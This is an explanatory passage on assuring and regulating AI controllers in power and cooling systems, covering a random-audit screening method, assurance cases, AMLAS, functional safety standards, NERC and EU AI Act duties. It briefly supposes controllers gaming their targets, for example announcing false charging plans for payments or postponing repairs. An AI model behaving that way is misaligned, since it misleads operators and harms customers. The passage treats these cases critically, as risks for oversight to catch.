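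Manoharan (2026), in *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift*, proposes a random audit of this shortcut. Each time a controller chooses an operating point, the program does the following:

1. It uses the linear approximation to give every outage a danger score.
2. It picks a random sample of outages and runs the full calculation on them.
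3. It starts with a low cut-off score and raises it for as long as the sample shows, with the chosen confidence, that the overload rate below the cut-off is within budget.
4. It runs the full calculation on every outage above the final cut-off and skips the unsampled ones below it.

Stopping at the first cut-off that fails matters because a program that tried every cut-off and kept the most convenient one would have many chances to pass by luck.

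The formula above gives the smallest useful sample. For a budget of 15% and 90% confidence, at least 15 sampled outages must lie below the cut-off, with no overloads among them. For a budget of 5% at the same confidence, the minimum is 45. If the approximation is poor, the cut-off stays low and the program checks more outages, which takes more computing time, but the guarantee still holds. The randomness comes from the program's own sample, so the guarantee does not require future conditions to resemble past ones.

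Manoharan compared this audit with simpler screens on a 1,354-bus test grid, after changing the operating conditions by scaling the loads.

| Screen | Overloads among skipped outages | Outages checked in full |
|---|---|---|
| Linear approximation | 33.5% | 1% |
| Linear approximation with a 10% margin | 33.6% | 1% |
| Cut-off chosen from past data | 67.1% | 0% |
| Most severe outages, same workload as the audit | 6.8% | 47% |
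| Random audit | 1.1% | 47% |

The linear approximation was almost useless here, since 34% of outages on this grid caused an overload. The audit probably did well because operating points were either mostly safe or almost entirely unsafe, and a small sample is enough to tell which. If the program checked everything at the unsafe third and a 20% sample at the rest, it would check $0.34 + 0.66 \times 0.2 = 47\%$ of outages, which matches the table. The paper also gives 23% for what appears to be the same setting, so the size of the saving is uncertain.

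In another test, on a 300-bus grid, Manoharan replaced a simple dispatch rule with an optimiser that minimised generation cost and ignored possible outages. The share of outages that would overload a line rose from 30% to 61%. A cut-off chosen under the old rule let through 16.6% overloads, above the 15% budget. The audit kept this figure to 4.3% but had to check 84% of outages. The optimiser was not a learned controller, and the screen was a linear formula. The method should work the same way with a trained policy because it examines only the resulting operating point, but Manoharan leaves that test to future work.

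A 15% budget is far weaker than the N-1 criterion. If the program skips 200 outages, up to 30 of them could overload a line without breaking the guarantee. At a budget of 1%, the program had to check every outage on the two smaller grids. The 90% confidence applies to each decision separately. A controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, so about 29 of them could exceed the budget. Covering the whole day at 90% confidence would raise the smallest clean sample from 15 outages to 50, which would be practical for many grids.

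Manoharan intends the method for setting priorities and recommends always checking the most damaging outages in full. The guarantee covers only overloaded lines, so it would not have covered the high voltages behind the Iberian blackout. Each check also relies on a trusted calculation that labels an outage safe or unsafe. No such calculation exists for breaker wear or household inconvenience, so a controller could pass every audit while neglecting both.

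### Claim, argument and evidence

Statistics can support a claim, but somebody still has to choose the claim and explain why the evidence bears on it. An assurance case is a document that does this in a form that a reviewer can attack. For the battery street, part of one might look like this:

- **Claim:** Every battery holds its promised reserve when an outage starts.
- **Argument:** The safety filter blocks any discharge below the reserve, provided that the charge reading is accurate and the filter is running.
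- **Evidence:** A formal proof of the filter's rule, calibration results for a random sample of charge sensors, and a log of every interruption to the filter.

Each proviso becomes a claim that needs its own evidence. If the company calibrated the sensors only in mild weather, a reviewer can point out that the proof relies on readings nobody has checked in a heatwave. Test reports alone would hide this gap. An assurance case is also one of the few formats that can include an unmeasured objective. The company could claim that hard cycling does not shorten battery life by more than a stated amount, and the lack of evidence listed under that claim would show that a capacity test is missing.

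The company does not have to include that claim, though. The people who write an assurance case usually want the system approved, and may collect only evidence that supports approval. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft and its crew of 14 found that the people preparing its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and missed the hazards that destroyed it. A reviewer should therefore ask the maintenance staff and the battery owners what the assurance case has left out.

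Researchers at the University of York published a method for building such cases for machine learning in 2021. AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, has six stages, each of which produces part of the argument and its evidence:

1. Define the learned component's role and the safety requirements that fall to it.
2. Turn these into requirements for the model, such as the largest acceptable prediction error.
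3. Show that the training and test data suit those requirements.
4. Justify how the developers chose and trained the model.
5. Verify the model with data or proofs that the developers did not use to build it.
6. Show that it still meets the requirements once connected to the real system.

For a cooling plant, the fifth stage could include model unit tests like those in the 2022 trial. The second stage is a useful check on the specification because developers must argue that a limit on prediction error prevents the hazard. But AMLAS starts from safety requirements already derived from a study of the whole system. If that study missed the house with medical equipment, developers have no reason to look for it in the later stages. Wear and mild discomfort may not count as safety hazards. AMLAS also addresses supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and an adaptation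 called AMLAS-RL extends it to reinforcement learning.

### A certificate for software that changes every day

An assurance case describes a particular controller, but the team in the 2022 cooling trial retrained its controller every day. Each version ran for at most one day, so no single version could accumulate 30,000 clean days, however long the trial continued.

If one retraining in 100 produces a policy that lacks a certified property, the chance that every version has the property over a year of daily retraining is $0.99^{365}$, or about 2.6%. The certificate would very likely be false on at least one day, even though the auditor was right about the version examined.

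The company could instead ask the auditor to certify the retraining procedure, including a test that each new version must pass before it runs. If retraining produces a faulty version every 100 days, a test that catches 95% of them would let one through about every five and a half years. The auditor would then have to check the basis for the 95% figure, perhaps by running the test on deliberately faulty versions.

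Freezing the policy avoids this work, but the policy can become outdated as equipment ages and tenants move. Retraining can make it differ from the policy that was certified. Putting the firm limits in a fixed safety filter helps with both problems, because the filter's proof does not depend on the policy's weights.

### The guidance from CISA and its partners

In December 2025, the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Australia and five other countries published voluntary joint guidance on AI in operational technology. Its four principles are that operators should understand AI, decide whether it suits the job, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely.

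CISA and ASD's ACSC give the most definite advice, writing that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, partly because they can invent plausible but false information. Most controllers of plants and grids are not language models, so this advice does not apply to them. For AI in general, the agencies warn only that it may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently.

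The agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop, but acknowledge that problems can escalate before staff notice. A controller that acts every five minutes would need 288 approvals a day, and a person giving that many is unlikely to examine each one. The agencies therefore also suggest safety thresholds and independent sensors that bring a person in at particular moments. These measures help only if staff can still run the plant themselves, and the agencies warn that people who rely on AI may lose that skill.

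Operators should also set performance and safety thresholds that trigger the switch to the fallback controller or to manual control. They should add AI failures to their existing emergency procedures. From vendors, they should demand:

- details of any AI features in a product, and where the models run
- notice if the vendor finds signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action
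- limits on using the plant's data for training
- a way to switch the AI features off

The duty to give notice could matter more than the others, because a vendor with hundreds of customers may see a fault that no single operator would recognise. An operator has to negotiate this duty into the contract, because the guidance is not binding.

The agencies tell operators to check continuously that AI meets the organisation's objectives, which could include unmeasured ones. Their worked example leaves those out. A fictional company uses AI to plan maintenance on a generator and aims to cut downtime by 25%, cut maintenance costs by 15% and raise equipment effectiveness by 10%. The example lists only one risk, replacing equipment too early. A system that postponed repairs could meet the cost and downtime targets for a while, with the damage appearing later.

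### Functional safety standards

CISA and ASD's ACSC say that international AI standards are mostly written for office-type computing, and that AI may not meet the strict standards for industrial safety. The main industrial standard is IEC 61508, which covers electronic systems that protect people, property or the environment from dangerous failures. It assigns each protective function a safety integrity level from 1 to 4. For a function that works continuously, level 1 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and level 4 fewer than one per 100 million hours.

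Testing alone cannot establish such rates. Demonstrating level 1 with 95% confidence would take about 34 years of operation without failure, and level 4 about 34,000 years. The standard therefore also prescribes how engineers specify, design, review and change a system. Reviewers expect to trace each requirement to a piece of code, which is hard to do with a neural network's weights. The 2010 edition recommends against using AI to correct faults in safety software at levels 2 to 4.

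Engineers can usually avoid the conflict by keeping the learned controller out of the protective function. A simple, separate device trips the chiller, and the controller only chooses setpoints. But the controller still affects how often the plant needs that device. Suppose the device fails one time in 100. If the plant needs it once every ten years, an unprotected event happens about once in 1,000 years. If a learned controller saves energy by running closer to the limit, the plant might need the device every year. An unprotected event would then happen about once in 100 years, even though the device is just as reliable. An auditor should ask for the number of trips and near-trips under both the learned controller and the one it replaced.

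ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in 2024, gives guidance on AI and functional safety but sets no requirements. It distinguishes between AI that performs a safety function, AI that can only influence one indirectly, and AI that has no effect on one. It also divides AI technologies into those that existing safety standards are enough to assess, those for which extra methods could fill the gaps, and those for which no adequate methods are known.

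Functional safety deals with dangerous failures, so it covers a battery that might catch fire but generally not one that wears out in six years instead of ten. The review preprint *Safety Assurance of AI-Enabled Power Cyber-Physical Systems* defines safety more broadly, to cover obeying operating constraints, resisting attack, and ensuring that people can understand and oversee the AI. A fleet controller could meet all three criteria and still wear out the batteries early if no constraint limits hard cycling.

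ANSI, the American standards institute, describes ISO/IEC 42001 as a certifiable standard for managing AI, with processes for documentation, monitoring and improvement. A certificate shows that a company has these processes, but not that a particular controller works or that the company monitors the right quantities.

### Rules for American grids

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory reliability standards for the bulk power system, and the federal energy regulator enforces them. According to Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026), generators can be penalized for unintentional violations as well as intentional ones, so a company may still be responsible when software made the decision. NERC's cybersecurity standards also require companies to control access and changes to important systems. That may be difficult when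 a company updates its models frequently, especially if it retrains them daily.

These duties concern the reliability and security of the large grid. They would not normally protect the owners of home batteries on a street, because those batteries connect to a local network. Market law comes closer to covering aims that were left out of a controller's written objective. Mondaq notes that bidding software can expose a generator to scrutiny for market manipulation, and regulators can investigate such behaviour even though no meter records it. A fleet operator that let its software announce false charging plans to collect payments could therefore have a legal problem as well as a badly chosen reward.

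In August 2026 no state utility commission had issued formal guidance on AI in utility operations, and only Arizona had opened a formal examination (Mondaq). On 17 September, New York's regulators began auditing how gas, water and electric utilities use AI (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*). This kind of audit could establish which utilities let software act without approval, a basic fact rarely found in published research.

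Several organisations are writing voluntary frameworks in the meantime. Rana published one in April 2026 for AI in the bulk electric system, with 111 controls in 11 domains. It maps the controls to NERC's cybersecurity standards, ISO/IEC 42001 and other documents, and a second paper in May used them to look for gaps in NERC's rules. The mapping helps a compliance team find topics it has overlooked, but showing that the controls prevent failures would require comparing operators who use them with operators who do not. A total score can also mislead, because a company that misses one of the 111 controls scores 99% however important that control is.

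Idaho National Laboratory's *Cognito Workbook 2026* (2026) helps organisations decide whether they are ready for AI. It lists clear objectives as one of six readiness principles, alongside matters such as data and skilled staff. It also has users choose safeguards according to the consequences of failure. This is a good place to raise an unmeasured aim, but a clear objective, such as "minimise the energy bill", can still be incomplete.

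EPRI (2026) announced a more practical project in August, called SAFERai.power. EPRI plans to produce a framework of failure modes and levels of autonomy, an open-source assessment tool, and templates for the evidence that vendors and utilities should supply. NERC is among the founding members, according to T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities*. The project will assess five qualities: safety, fairness, accountability, explainability and reliability. If the finished templates call for evidence of how a controller divides a burden between customers, a utility would have to measure something that an ordinary reward function omits. It could comply without measuring anything if the templates require only a fairness policy.

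### Critical infrastructure under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is binding, and it puts certain infrastructure software in its high-risk class. The category covers AI systems intended as safety components in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. For these systems, the Act requires the provider, usually the company that develops and sells the system, to:

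- manage foreseeable risks throughout the system's life
- check that its training and test data are suitable
- keep technical documentation and design the system to record logs
- make effective human oversight possible
- achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity
- monitor the system after sale and report serious incidents

The organisation that uses the system must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it and keep its logs. For critical infrastructure, the provider generally assesses its own compliance, without an outside body.

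These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this category, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The underlying obligations remain in place, as Bhavsar (2026) stresses in *AI Regulation In The Energy Sector Is Not Slowing Down*, a note for energy companies. Before December 2027, a European operator cannot assume that a vendor has produced the documents the Act will require.

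Whether a controller that only minimises cost belongs in this class depends on the meaning of "safety component". The 2024 text of the Act covers a component that performs a safety function, or one whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. For infrastructure, an explanatory recital describes safety components more narrowly, as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, or people and property, but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function. Its examples are water-pressure monitors and fire-alarm controls in cloud computing centres.

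A battery controller that only lowers the energy bill protects nothing, so it seems to fall outside the recital's description. The second half of the definition could still include it if a malfunction could endanger people or property, for example by overloading a transformer or cutting power to medical equipment. The case for exclusion is strongest when independent protections make every possible setpoint harmless, and weaker when the controller can switch off supply or exhaust a reserve that people depend on. A company should check the amended text and take legal advice before it relies on either reading.

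The wording also creates some odd boundaries. It lists heating but not cooling, so the university cooling plant in the 2022 trial would probably fall outside the high-risk class, while cooling for a data centre might count as part of critical digital infrastructure. A vendor that adds a learned safety function to a cost optimiser may take on duties it would have avoided by selling the optimiser alone. Buyers should therefore not assume that a product is safer because it falls outside the high-risk class.

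For controllers inside the class, the Act deals with retraining more directly than most standards do. If a provider describes planned changes in its original assessment, those changes do not require a new one. This would suit a daily retraining procedure with fixed tests and limits. It also makes the original assessment very important, because a procedure that omits battery wear could produce hundreds of versions with the same omission.

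The Act requires some evidence about unmeasured objectives, but only where neglecting them creates a foreseeable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A provider that knows some homes run medical equipment should consider their backup power, even if the reward function omits it. No comparable duty requires the provider to study ordinary battery wear or how much owners mind a low reserve. How the Act treats fairness between homes is less clear. It requires some organisations to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start using a high-risk system, but it exempts critical-infrastructure systems.
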